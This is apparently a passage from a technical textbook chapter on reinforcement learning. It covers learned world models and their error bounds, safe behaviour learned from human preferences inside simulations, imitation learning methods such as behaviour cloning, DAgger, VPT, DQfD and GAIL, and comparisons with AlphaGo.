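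Its average cost fell from 10.70 to 0.60, where anything up to 1 counts as safe. Its average return fell from 0.50 to 0.14, on a scale set by the lowest and highest returns in the data. Part of the original return came from breaking the rules, so the drop overstates the return lost to caution alone. On several tasks, though, the safe agent earned almost no return.

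## Learned world models

PROCO used a learned model of how the robot moves to generate the imagined steps it added to its recordings. Many agents rely on such a model throughout their training. In reinforcement learning, a world model usually consists of learned versions of the task's transition and reward functions, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues explain in *World Models* (2026). With both, an agent can try an action in the model first, where a fall uses up only computing time.

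### The learning loop

The agent acts in the real environment and stores each state, action, reward and next state. It then fits a neural network to this record and uses the network to plan, or to train a policy on simulated episodes. It acts again with the improved policy, adds the new experience to the record and refits the network. It has to refit the network because the improved policy reaches states that the earlier record doesn't cover.

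If the agent sees images, an encoder first compresses each one into a short list of numbers, the latent state. The model then predicts the next latent state instead of every pixel.

The loop needs fewer real trials because the agent can use each one many times. On the island, an agent that has drowned once in a cell can rule out every route to the goal through that cell. *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models* (2026) explains that if the model is close enough to the real environment, the policy can improve entirely in simulation, and the agent needs real experience only to build the model. But the model adds no information about harm, because it copies the reward as the designer wrote it, without a penalty for drowning.

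### Tree search and training in imagination

MuZero, a program from DeepMind, plans afresh at every move. One network turns the observation into a latent state. A second takes a latent state and an action and predicts the reward and the next latent state. A third estimates the value of a latent state and gives a probability $p(a\mid s)$ for each action. Starting from the current state, the program grows a tree of possible continuations. On each pass it moves down the tree, and at each state $s$ it picks the action with the highest score, which in simplified form is

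$$Q(s,a)+c\,p(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)} .$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found so far after taking that action, $N$ counts visits, and $c$ sets the weight on exploration. At the edge of the tree, the program adds one new state and uses its estimated value to update the averages along the path. After a fixed number of passes, it favours the action with the most visits. The visit counts also become the training target for the action prior $p$, so each search improves the prior that guides later searches. A language model can supply that prior instead.

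MuZero's latent states are trained only to give correct rewards, values and action probabilities, so they do not have to resemble the observations and can leave out details such as the colour of a wall. Zidan and colleagues note that MuZero reached superhuman performance in several domains without being given the rules.

The Dreamer series of agents does most of its computing beforehand. Dreamer starts from a stored real state, lets the current policy act inside the model for a few steps, and trains the policy on the result. Because these imagined episodes are short, a value network estimates the reward that would follow. The training target for the value of each state is

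$$R_t=r_t+\gamma\bigl[(1-\lambda)\,v_t+\lambda R_{t+1}\bigr],$$

where $r_t$ is the imagined reward and $v_t$ the value network's estimate of what follows. At $\lambda=0$ the target uses one imagined reward and then the estimate, and at $\lambda=1$ it uses all the imagined rewards before the final estimate. A trained Dreamer policy needs no search when it acts.

When an agent plans with a learned model, a wrong prediction affects its immediate choice of action, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out. In imagined training, the error enters the policy and the value estimates, so it can affect later decisions too.

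The designs also differ in what data they can learn from. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced DreamerV3, removed one training signal at a time and found that the agent's performance depended mostly on learning to reconstruct its observations, and less on rewards and values. Such a model can learn from recordings without rewards, so it is suitable for training on other people's data.

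### When a world model is prior knowledge

A learned world model counts as prior knowledge only when it brings in knowledge from outside the agent's own trials on the task, for example from pretraining. In *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026) took five encoders pretrained on general images and video, kept them fixed, and trained only the predictor on robot data. The choice of encoder affected both how far ahead the model could guide actions and how often the robot succeeded.

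A model can also carry over to new tasks. If the goal on the island moves, the agent's values are wrong, but its predictions of where each step leads are still right. *Dream to Remember* (2026) describes a world model that was trained once, on six hours of a person steering a robot arm around a tabletop, then frozen and used to improve an existing policy on three tasks in turn. Success rates on the real robot rose by 40, 20 and 30 percentage points, from 50 to 55% at the start, without further training on the robot. Each figure is based on 20 episodes, and the starting policy had already learned from 100 demonstrations per task.

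A learned model can also use known physics. *A Survey on Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to add it. Engineers can train the model on data that reflect the physics, such as the output of a simulator. They can add a penalty to the training loss for predictions that break a law, such as conservation of momentum. Or they can build the network so that it cannot break the law. If a learned model of a pendulum adds 1% to its energy at each step, the simulated pendulum has 2.7 times its starting energy after 100 steps. A Hamiltonian network, whose structure conserves energy, avoids this drift. But if the real pendulum has friction, the network will wrongly predict that it swings forever.

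Some world models read text as well, and a language model can itself serve as a world model.

### How prediction errors grow

If a model predicts the next state correctly 95% of the time, independently at each step, it predicts all 20 steps of a sequence correctly with probability $0.95^{20}\approx0.36$. Real models may do worse, because after one mistake the model takes its own wrong prediction as input, and that input may be unlike anything in its training data.

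The simulation lemma, which goes back to Kearns and Singh in 2002, turns errors in prediction into errors in return. Consider a task of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Let $\epsilon_r$ be the largest error in the predicted reward for any state and action. Let $\epsilon_p$ be the largest total variation distance between the true and predicted distributions of the next state, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two give to any event. If $J(\pi)$ is the true expected return of a policy, without discounting, and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return in the model, then for every policy

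$$\bigl|J(\pi)-\hat J(\pi)\bigr|\le H\epsilon_r+\frac{H(H-1)}{2}\,R_{\max}\,\epsilon_p .$$

This form follows from the bounds in *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). The first term adds up the reward errors. The second term covers errors in the predicted state. At each step, such an error misplaces at most a share $\epsilon_p$ of the probability, which in the worst case changes all the remaining reward. There are $H-1$ rewards left after the first step, $H-2$ after the second, and so on, for a total of $H(H-1)/2$.

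With exact rewards of at most 1 per step and $\epsilon_p=0.05$, the error bound is 2.25 for 10 steps, 9.5 for 20 and 39 for 40. Doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the bound but only doubles the maximum total reward.

A simple case comes close to this bound. A robot earns 1 point for each of 20 steps it begins on a path, and after each step it has a 5% chance of falling into a ditch and earning nothing more. A model that omits the ditch predicts a return of 20, but the true expected return is 12.8. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) cites a 2024 result by Lobel and Parr that no better analysis can remove this dependence on the horizon.

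For discounted returns, the version in *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026), rewritten with total variation, is

$$\bigl|V^{\pi}-\hat V^{\pi}\bigr|\le\frac{\epsilon_r}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_p}{1-\gamma}\,V_{\max},\qquad V_{\max}=\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}.$$

To guarantee values within 10% of the maximum when rewards are exact, $\epsilon_p$ may be about 1.1% at $\gamma=0.9$ but only 0.1% at $\gamma=0.99$.

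These bounds assume that the worst error occurs everywhere. *Memphis* (2026) proves a version that weights each error by how often the agent reaches the situation where it occurs, so errors in situations the agent never reaches do no harm. However, Zhu and colleagues show that even a tiny error can reverse the ranking of two actions with nearly equal value.

Better training can slow the growth of errors. *Embodied Graph* (2026) reports that a model built around relations between objects keeps its error nearly stable over long simulated runs, unlike DreamerV3. Alrasheed and colleagues trained a predictor on its own outputs for five steps at a time, and its 30-step simulations were good enough to rank an expert's actions above random ones.

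### How a policy exploits its model

A planner looks for the plan with the highest predicted return, but a plan can score highly either because it is good or because the model overrates it. Suppose 100 plans are all worth 0, and the model's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan then has an average predicted value of about 2.5. With 10,000 plans the figure is about 3.9, so a more thorough search finds larger errors, a problem called model exploitation. A policy trained on experience simulated by the model gradually drifts towards the same kind of error, favouring states where the model overestimates return. For example, a simulated robot may learn to take a shortcut through a wall because the model wrongly predicts that it can.

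An agent that trusts its world model without checks can do worse than an agent that has none. Zhu and colleagues tested language models that complete tasks by calling software tools. On one benchmark, Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 69% of tasks without a world model and in 22.5% when it always followed its world model.

One remedy is to use an ensemble, which is several models trained on the same data from different random starting points. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ where data are scarce, so a large difference warns that the predictions may be wrong. Training five models takes about five times as much compute as training one, and all five may still make the same mistake because they lack the same data.

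Pessimism uses such a warning to lower the predicted reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\kappa\,u(s,a),$$

where $u$ measures uncertainty and $\kappa$ sets the caution. Suppose an unfamiliar plan has a predicted return of 10 and a total uncertainty of 3, and a familiar one has 6 and 0.5. At $\kappa=1$ the agent picks the unfamiliar plan, 7 against 5.5. At $\kappa=2$ it picks the familiar one, 5 against 4, and loses 4 points if the original predictions were right. In the tool test, a pessimistic rule brought success only up to 42%, still far below the agent alone. Dual-Frontier, the method of Zhu and colleagues, follows the model only when the predicted gain exceeds an estimated bound on the model's error, and reached 78%.

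Short rollouts, or simulated episodes, give errors less time to build up. *DexWAC* (2026), a system for robot hands, starts each one from a real observation and keeps it short. But short rollouts also limit how far ahead the agent can look. Alrasheed and colleagues tested this limit on 16 simulated tasks that take an expert 16 to 53 steps, using a planner that looks five steps ahead and prefers the actions that bring it closest to a target. Even when they replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which makes no errors, success fell from 92% to 41% when the target moved from five to twenty steps away. Closeness to a distant target is a poor guide because a gripper may have to move away from the target first to get a hold on an object.

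The robot succeeded in 23% of episodes when it used the learned model to plan for distant goals without feedback. Replanning from new observations raised this to 30%, and simulating all the way to the goal raised it to 47%. Supplying nearby subgoals, which requires an expert's demonstration, raised it to 76%.

### Diamonds in Minecraft

Finding a diamond in the video game Minecraft takes a long chain of tasks, from chopping wood to smelting iron and digging deep underground. Experienced players need about 20 minutes. DreamerV3 was the first agent to learn to do this from scratch without human data, within 100 million steps of its own play, or about 1,400 hours of game time.

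In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) did not let their agent play at all during training, a condition closer to robotics. The agent, Dreamer 4, learned from 2,541 hours of recordings of paid players, including their mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned to predict the video from earlier frames and actions, then to copy the players and predict rewards, which the researchers derived from events in the recordings. Finally, it practised inside the model, with a KL penalty for moving away from the copied policy. The penalty also limits exploitation by keeping the agent near behaviour that the data cover. The network has 2 billion parameters, and the team trained its models on 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU v5p chips.

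Dreamer 4 played 1,000 test games of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found a diamond in 0.7%. An agent based on the vision-language model Gemma 3, trained to copy the same recordings, made an iron pickaxe in 11% and never found a diamond. Practice inside the world model helped most on the hardest steps.

To test Dreamer 4's world model itself, a person played inside it and completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. Dreamer 4's model still has a memory of only 9.6 seconds, and inventory items sometimes change by themselves.

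The model needed few action labels, which is useful because video without them is far easier to collect. With all the video but action labels for only 100 hours of it, the model got 85 to 100% of the benefit of full labels, depending on the measure.

Ryu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models*, make more use of such video. Their agent, Mirror, divides the problem differently:

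$$\underbrace{p(o'\mid o)\;p(a\mid o,o')}_{\text{Mirror}}\;=\;\underbrace{p(o'\mid o,a)\;\pi(a\mid o)}_{\text{world model and policy}} ,$$

where $o$ stands for the observations so far and $o'$ for the next one. Both sides give the probability of an action together with its outcome. In Dreamer 4, one part of the network predicts the result of an action and another chooses the action. In Mirror, a video network predicts what a skilled player would see next, and a second network works out which action would produce it. The video network needs no action labels. It is a world model only in a loose sense, however, because it cannot compare the results of different actions before the agent takes one.

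Ryu and colleagues built Mirror by further training Cosmos3-Nano, a 14-billion-parameter video model from NVIDIA, on 2,916 hours of Minecraft recordings. This training took about 4,700 hours of computing on H200 graphics chips. With a second network trained on labelled actions, Mirror found a diamond in 5.5% of 128 games, nearly eight times Dreamer 4's rate. Mirror also benefited from Cosmos3's earlier training and used a different procedure for choosing subgoals, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the new design.

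In another version, the second network learned from scratch by playing for 140 hours without rewards or action labels. This self-taught Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 15.6% of games but found no diamonds. After the same amount of play, DreamerV3 made an iron pickaxe in 1.7% of games, even though it had rewards and simplified crafting.

### Teaching safe behaviour inside a model

An agent with a good world model still needs a person to define which outcomes are harmful. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) trains an ensemble of networks to imitate a human supervisor's decisions to block actions. Before the agent acts, a world model simulates what would follow. If the ensemble classifies the simulated outcome as catastrophic, the system blocks the action and plans a safer one. This resembles a shield but doesn't guarantee safety, because both the world model and the judgement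 of harm are learned.

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, use the simulation to teach the reward as well. Their method, DROPJ, starts with recordings that contain no rewards. In the main experiment, they recorded 600 drives of a simulated racing car, each 1,000 steps long. Most were safe, and some included deliberate mistakes. They trained a world model on these drives, and a person then drove inside the model for ten episodes of about 30 seconds, sometimes going off the road on purpose.

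The person next compared 500 pairs of short clips from these simulated drives. For each pair, the program asked whether each clip was safe, and only if both were safe did it ask which was better. From the answers it trained a reward model. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total predicted rewards of the two clips, the model's probability that the person prefers the first is

$$P(1\succ2)=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}} .$$

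When a person prefers the first clip, ordinary preference learning trains the reward model towards a probability of 1 for that preference. DROPJ uses a target of 1 only if the second clip was unsafe, and 0.75 if the first was just better driving. A target of 0.75 corresponds to a reward difference of $R_1-R_2=\ln 3\approx1.1$. No finite difference reaches a target of 1, so training keeps widening the reward gap between safe and unsafe clips. Kazantzidis and colleagues present the priority for safety as a theorem, but their argument is about how strongly each answer affects the reward model and does not guarantee safe driving.

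The car then drives by planning. Every four steps, it simulates 15 candidate action sequences, each 15 steps long, and begins executing the one with the highest predicted reward.

DROPJ's closest predecessor is ReQueST, introduced in 2020, which also learns a world model from reward-free recordings and has a person judge simulated behaviour. In ReQueST, however, a program generates the clips, searching for those whose labels would be most informative. The person labels single moments as good, neutral or unsafe, the reward model is retrained, and the cycle repeats. Kazantzidis and colleagues ran both methods and a mixed version in which a person controls the agent inside the world model but gives ReQueST's kind of label.

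| Method | Human answers | Minutes answering | Minutes making clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReQueST | 3,675 labels | 102 | 242, by computer while the person waits |
| Person drives, then labels moments | 2,205 labels | 61 | 5 |
| Person drives, then compares clips | 500 comparisons | 59 | 5 |
| DROPJ | 500 comparisons with safety answers | 66 | 5 |

The table leaves out the 600 recorded drives. At half a minute each, they would take about five hours.

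A conventional agent that learned by driving in the real environment spent about 50,000 steps on the grass during training. The methods in the table spent none because they learned entirely inside the model, although the recordings included some unsafe driving. Over ten test drives, DROPJ left the road significantly less often than either version with plain comparisons, but it scored significantly lower than the better of them because it slowed down for bends. When a second person answered all the questions, the car never left the road in testing and scored about 2,090, compared with about 2,800 for the conventional agent.

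DROPJ depends heavily on correct answers about unsafe clips. Its safety collapsed when the researchers falsified more than 15% of these answers, but it lost little when they falsified 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe. The two people disagreed about unsafe clips in only 6 of the 293 cases that both answered, but they both skipped 172 of 600 questions, partly because the simulated video was unclear.

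A harder version with potholes and other cars needed 800 recordings, 60 simulated drives and 1,500 comparisons. The comparisons took about nine seconds each, or nearly four hours in total. Kazantzidis and colleagues could reduce one kind of accident by changing the targets, but this sometimes increased another kind. With less weight on grass, the car kept a safer distance from potholes but drove on the grass more often.

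### What a world model costs

Recordings without accidents are a problem for world models too, because nothing in them contradicts a prediction that the robot on the island can walk across the water. Kazantzidis and colleagues suggest staging failures for their own recordings with cheap props, such as foam barriers for a car or plastic cups for a robot that might drop china. For a cliff, they would record the approach and treat being near the edge as unsafe, but someone still has to foresee each danger to stage it.

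Failures during learning also provide this information, if they can be tolerated. *WorldSample* (2026) reports that data from a robot that was still learning, including its failures and recoveries, made the world model more accurate in situations the expert demonstrations didn't cover. With simulated practice added, the average success rate on five real tasks was 82%, compared with 56% for an earlier method without it.

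The computing needed to train a world model varies enormously. The racing-car model took about 10 hours on a single older graphics chip, and the version with potholes and other cars took 42 hours. The general robot model in *RISE* (2026) took about seven days on 16 H100 chips, before any training on a particular task. Much of the simulated experience may also be unusable. In one test, *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) filtered simulated episodes for progress on the task and consistency with the robot's actions, and kept at most 553 of 3,000 in the first round and 365 in the second.

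Validating a world model still requires the real environment. Low prediction error is not enough, because when Alrasheed and colleagues made their predictor 81 times larger, its predictions improved but the range over which it could guide actions did not grow. *WoVR+* (2026) describes a more direct check that ran two policies on three robot tasks, with 120 trials of each policy on each task in the model and another 120 on the real robot. Success rates in the two settings had a correlation of 0.97, but the check took 720 real trials. It also covers only those policies, and further training in the model can lead a policy into states that the trials never reached.

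A formal guarantee would take far more samples. Zhu and colleagues give a number that is enough to certify every improvement above a chosen size. For a task with 48 states, four actions, 20 steps and rewards of at most 1 per step, certifying a gain of 1 point with 95% confidence by their method takes about 12 million samples of each action in each state, even if the model is perfect.

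## Learning from human demonstrations

Dreamer 4 learned to imitate human players from recordings before practising in its world model, and many other agents start the same way. A demonstration is a recorded sequence of states and actions from someone doing the task. It can show the agent a solution it would almost never find by chance, and nobody has to write a rule or a model first. But it covers only the situations the demonstrator encountered.

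### Behaviour cloning

The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats the recordings as ordinary training data, with the state as the input and the demonstrator's action as the correct answer. If $D$ is the set of recorded pairs and $\theta$ stands for the weights of the policy network, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\;-\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

A demonstrated state-action pair adds 0.11 to the loss if the policy gives the action a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the probability is 0.1. The objective contains no reward, and the agent doesn't act during training, so it causes no harm while it learns.

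When the clone acts, one mistake makes the next more likely. Suppose every recording on the island follows the shortest route to the goal. If the clone steps right instead, it enters a cell closer to the water that no recording covers, and its next move depends on how the network happens to generalise.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the damage can grow with the square of the task's length. Let each of $T$ steps cost between 0 and 1, and let the clone disagree with the expert with probability $\varepsilon$ in the states the expert visits. If $\pi^*$ is the expert's policy, then

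$$J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi^*)+\varepsilon T^2 .$$

The cloned policy has $T$ chances to make a mistake, and each mistake can affect up to $T$ steps, so the extra cost can be as high as $\varepsilon T^2$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$, this bound is 100, which is the most any policy can incur in 100 steps, so it guarantees nothing. If the policy has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step and incurs a cost of 1 for every step from its first mistake onwards, its expected cost is about 37. If it always recovered immediately, its expected cost would be 1.

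More recordings of the same kind may not help. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) trained a policy to imitate a person steering a kart around a track that floats in space. Extra laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the person's laps were nearly alike and contained few recoveries. In a Super Mario game, the imitating policy often got stuck against obstacles. Its expert had always jumped well before reaching them, so the recordings never showed how to get free.

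Robot engineers often make the policy commit to several actions at a time. The usual argument for this, described in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026), is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. With ten actions per decision, a 100-step task takes only ten decisions, but the robot cannot react to anything it sees between decisions.

A clone that always picks the most likely action can do better than a mediocre demonstrator who presses the right button 70% of the time and errs at random otherwise. But it also learns the demonstrator's consistent mistakes, such as a detour they always take.

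### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), which collects data in the states the learner reaches. It first trains a clone on the expert's recordings. The clone then acts, and the expert gives the correct action for each state it reached. DAgger adds these answers to the data, trains a new clone on everything, and repeats. At the end it keeps the clone that performs best in validation.

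With enough rounds and data, the guarantee becomes

$$J_c(\pi)\le J_c(\pi^*)+u\,\varepsilon T+O(1).$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states the learner itself visits, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can recover almost at once, $u$ is about 1. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$, the main term is then about 1, compared with 100 for cloning.

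However, even an expert cannot recover from some mistakes, such as stepping off a cliff, and $u$ may then be as large as $T$. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that in the worst case, no way of querying the expert improves on cloning. DAgger's advantage is therefore greatest where mistakes are easy to correct.

Both games allowed that. After 15 rounds of one lap each, the kart no longer fell off the track. Mario covered about 3,000 of some 4,200 to 4,300 units of distance per stage.

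The expert has to stay available throughout training to label the situations the learner gets into. Each lap of the kart produced about 1,000 images, so over 15 laps the expert had to give the correct steering for about 15,000. For Mario, the expert was a planning program with access to the game's internal state, so no person had to label anything. The learner also has to make mistakes during training. This was harmless in the kart game, which put the kart back on the track after a fall, but the same mistake could destroy a real car. In a common variant, a person takes control only when the learner goes wrong.

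DAgger still learns only to imitate its expert. To outperform the expert, an agent needs other information about which actions are good, usually a reward.

### Video PreTraining

An agent can start with a policy cloned from human play and then improve by trial and error. The cloned policy sometimes earns rewards that random play would almost never reach. OpenAI's Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) tried this on a large scale in Minecraft in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. Their agent used a mouse and keyboard and took 20 actions per second. Collecting one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, which an agent that attacks at random half the time would manage about once in $10^{18}$ tries.

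The internet has plenty of Minecraft video, but most of it doesn't include the players' key presses and mouse movements. The team paid contractors $20 an hour to play while a program recorded both. It used 1,962 hours of these recordings to train an inverse dynamics model, which infers an action from the frames before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the action's result. The model identified 90.6% of key presses correctly.

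The researchers found about 270,000 hours of video online, kept 70,000, and used the model to label the actions. They then trained a network with half a billion parameters to imitate the players, which took nine days on 720 V100 graphics chips. The network could chop down trees and make planks, but it built only 0.19 crafting tables per hour, while the contractors built 5.44.

The team trained a smaller clone further on about 3,000 hours of video from the start of games. They then trained it by reinforcement learning over about 1.3 million ten-minute games, more than twenty years of play, with a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. The resulting agent collected diamonds in almost 20% of games and made the pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal collected diamonds in 15% of games and made the pickaxe in 12%. An agent that started from random weights earned almost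 no reward.

Two variations show what a starting policy has to provide. Without the extra training on early-game video, the agent learned to build a furnace but never to smelt iron. The researchers think the clone smelted iron too rarely for practice to reinforce it. A mediocre demonstrator is therefore good enough only if the clone sometimes does the right thing. When the team instead removed a KL penalty for moving away from the clone, progress stopped after 100,000 games. While learning to chop wood, the agent had probably forgotten skills that would have earned rewards later.

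The contractor recordings behind these results cost about $40,000. All the recordings used in the paper cost about $90,000, and the project spent $160,000 on contractors in total, partly on data it never used. Baker and colleagues estimate that 100 hours of recordings, costing $2,000, would have been enough for most of the results. None of these figures includes computing costs.

### Demonstrations in the replay buffer

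An agent can also keep learning from the recordings while it practises. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) introduces DQfD, which builds on an algorithm that learns action values by repeatedly sampling past steps from a replay buffer. DQfD places the demonstrations in this buffer and never overwrites them. Before the agent acts, DQfD makes 750,000 updates on the demonstrations alone.

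Ordinary value learning would go wrong at this stage. It estimates the value of an action as the reward plus the highest value available in the next state. The recordings usually show only one action in each state, so the estimates for the other actions are arbitrary, and the algorithm would pick whichever it overrates most. DQfD adds a loss that holds those estimates down:

$$\max_a\bigl[Q(s,a)+\ell(a_E,a)\bigr]-Q(s,a_E),$$

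where $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action and $\ell$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. If the demonstrator's action has an estimated value of 2.0 and the best alternative 1.9, the loss is $2.7-2.0=0.7$. It reaches zero only when the demonstrator's action leads by at least 0.8. The full training loss also includes value errors over one and ten steps and a penalty on large network weights.

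Once the agent starts to play, the extra loss applies only to the recorded steps, so the agent can prefer other actions in its own experience.

Hester and colleagues had a person play 42 Atari games, between three and twelve times each, and used the recordings to train DQfD, an algorithm that also learns from its own play. Over the first million steps, DQfD outscored a similar algorithm without demonstrations in 41 of the games. The other algorithm needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the person's best score in 14 games, while pure imitation fell short of the person in all 42.

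The person played Breakout and Pong much worse than the algorithm did without demonstrations, yet DQfD beat the person's best score in both games. Poor demonstrations therefore did not limit DQfD to the person's level, although the extra loss keeps pushing it towards the person's choices in the recorded states, including the bad ones. The demonstrations were especially useful in games with rare rewards, such as Pitfall, where DQfD was the first of these methods to score above zero.

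### Inferring the reward

Inverse reinforcement learning uses demonstrations to infer what the demonstrator was trying to achieve. It looks for a reward function under which the demonstrator does better than anyone else, and then trains a policy on that reward. A common version, which Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, write in terms of costs, is equivalent to

$$\max_r\;\Bigl(\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[r]-\max_\pi\bigl(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]+H(\pi)\bigr)\Bigr),$$

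where $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ and $H(\pi)$ measures how random the policy is. The inner maximum is a reinforcement-learning problem of its own, and the algorithm may have to solve it again for every reward function it considers. This makes many such methods extremely expensive.

Ho and Ermon proved that with no restriction on the reward function, the whole procedure ends in a policy that takes each action in each state exactly as often as the demonstrator. Their method, GAIL, aims for that match without working out a reward function first. It trains a second network, the discriminator, to estimate the probability $D(s,a)$ that a state and action came from the agent and not from the demonstrator. Leaving out a term for randomness, the objective is

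$$\min_\pi\max_D\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\log D(s,a)]+\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[\log(1-D(s,a))].$$

*Imitation Learning* (2021) describes GAIL as a loop that runs the policy, updates the discriminator, and then improves the policy with a TRPO step. In effect, the agent's reward is $-\log D$, where $D$ is the discriminator's output. If the agent takes an action in some state three times as often as the demonstrator, a perfect discriminator outputs 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. The output falls to 0.25 and the reward rises to 1.39 when the demonstrator takes the action three times as often as the agent. The agent therefore shifts towards actions it takes less often than the demonstrator, until the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere.

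Since GAIL scores the agent in every state it visits, the agent learns to avoid drifting away from the demonstrator's states. But unlike cloning, GAIL requires the agent to act in the environment throughout training. It also trains the agent to match the demonstrator's faults. If the demonstrator takes a detour on 30% of trips, the ideal GAIL agent does too.

Apprenticeship learning, a related approach, allows only reward functions built from features that an engineer chooses, such as reaching the goal and time taken. It looks for a policy that does better than the demonstrator under all of these reward functions, so it can drop a detour that improves none of the features. If the engineer leaves out something the demonstrator cared about, the agent will ignore it too.

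### Staying close to the data

In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from recordings with rewards and cannot try actions itself. If it overrates an action that nobody recorded, no trial will correct the error. Many methods therefore add a KL penalty that uses the policy that produced the data as the action prior. Suppose mediocre demonstrators choose the better of two actions only 10% of the time, and its value is higher by 1. With a penalty of strength $\alpha=1$, the new policy chooses it 23% of the time, and with $\alpha=0.25$, 86% of the time. The agent can pick out the best parts of mediocre recordings, but it cannot choose an action that the demonstrators never took.

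In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence applied a related method to robots. Their model takes in camera images and a written command and outputs movements. They first trained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot. The robot then practised each task while the researchers recorded whether each attempt succeeded, and an expert sometimes stepped in to correct a mistake.

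A value network learned from all these recordings to predict how many steps remained until success. The system used these predictions to label each action as better or worse than expected, and the policy trained on every recording with the label as an extra input. When deployed, the policy always receives the "better" label. A clumsy attempt is therefore still useful in training as an example of the "worse" label.

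On some of the hardest tasks, this practice more than doubled the number the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. One robot made espresso for 13 hours straight. The gains include the effect of the expert's corrections, so they do not measure the value of reward alone.

Smaller sets of demonstrations can also be a useful start. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), a robot model learned from 40 to 200 demonstrations per task. Reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model then raised its average success rate over four tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The rate rose from 33.3% to 83.3% on a task with a cup, and from 95% to 100% on a task the model had already learned well from demonstrations. In *EXPO-FT* (2026), a pretrained robot policy became highly reliable after an average of 19.1 minutes of practice, but a person had to reset the scene after every attempt.

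### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

All these agents began with human data and then improved on it. Some researchers suspect that starting from human data also holds an agent back, because the agent keeps human habits it would not have developed by itself. The best-known test of this idea is in the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo learned to predict experts' moves from a set of 30 million, then improved by playing against itself, and in 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol.

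AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, started from random play and knew only the rules. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network and search method, so this match alone is weak evidence about the effect of human data. DeepMind therefore trained a network of the new design on human games. That network was better at predicting professional moves, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within a day.

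AlphaGo Master is a closer comparison because it shared most of AlphaGo Zero's design but learned from human games before practising against itself. After 40 days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89 games to 11. Master also used some hand-designed inputs, so the human games may not explain the whole difference. The results show that a program can reach superhuman strength in Go without human games, but they are weaker evidence that those games do lasting harm to a program that keeps practising.

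Go is also unusually well suited to learning without human demonstrations. Its rules are exact, so a program can compute the result of any move and determine the winner. Self-play provides an opponent of equal strength and requires only computation. At about 200 moves a game, AlphaGo Zero played around a billion moves in its first three days, over thirty times as many as AlphaGo's human examples. MuZero later learned Go without being given the rules, but it too could play as many games as it needed. A robot that breaks something in each failed attempt cannot practise on that scale.

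Researchers may stop needing human data once they find better ways to explore. Minecraft partly fits this pattern. In 2022, Baker and colleagues made almost no progress without human video, but a year later DreamerV3 learned to collect diamonds without human data, though with simplified crafting. The opposing view is that starting from human data will remain useful wherever the number of possible strategies is vast, because it shortens the search. Human data also matters where mistakes are permanent, since better exploration cannot make a fatal action safe to try.

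*Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) points out that people perform some tasks too badly to provide useful demonstrations. They may still be able to judge how well an agent is doing, which often takes less effort than demonstrating.

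## Human advice, feedback and intervention

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) defines advice as anything a teacher communicates to the agent without carrying out the task. Judging the agent's performance is one form of advice. The forms differ in how much the agent still has to learn on its own.

| What the person supplies | Example on the island | What the agent still has to learn |
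|---|---|---|
| A rule | "Next to water, never step into it" | How to reach the goal |
| A suggested action | "Go down now" | What to do when nobody is advising |
| A rating | "Bad", after a step to the right | Which action would have been better |
| A comparison | "The first trip was better than the second" | Which moves made it better |
| A veto | Blocking a step into the water | How to reach the goal, and what to do once the person leaves |

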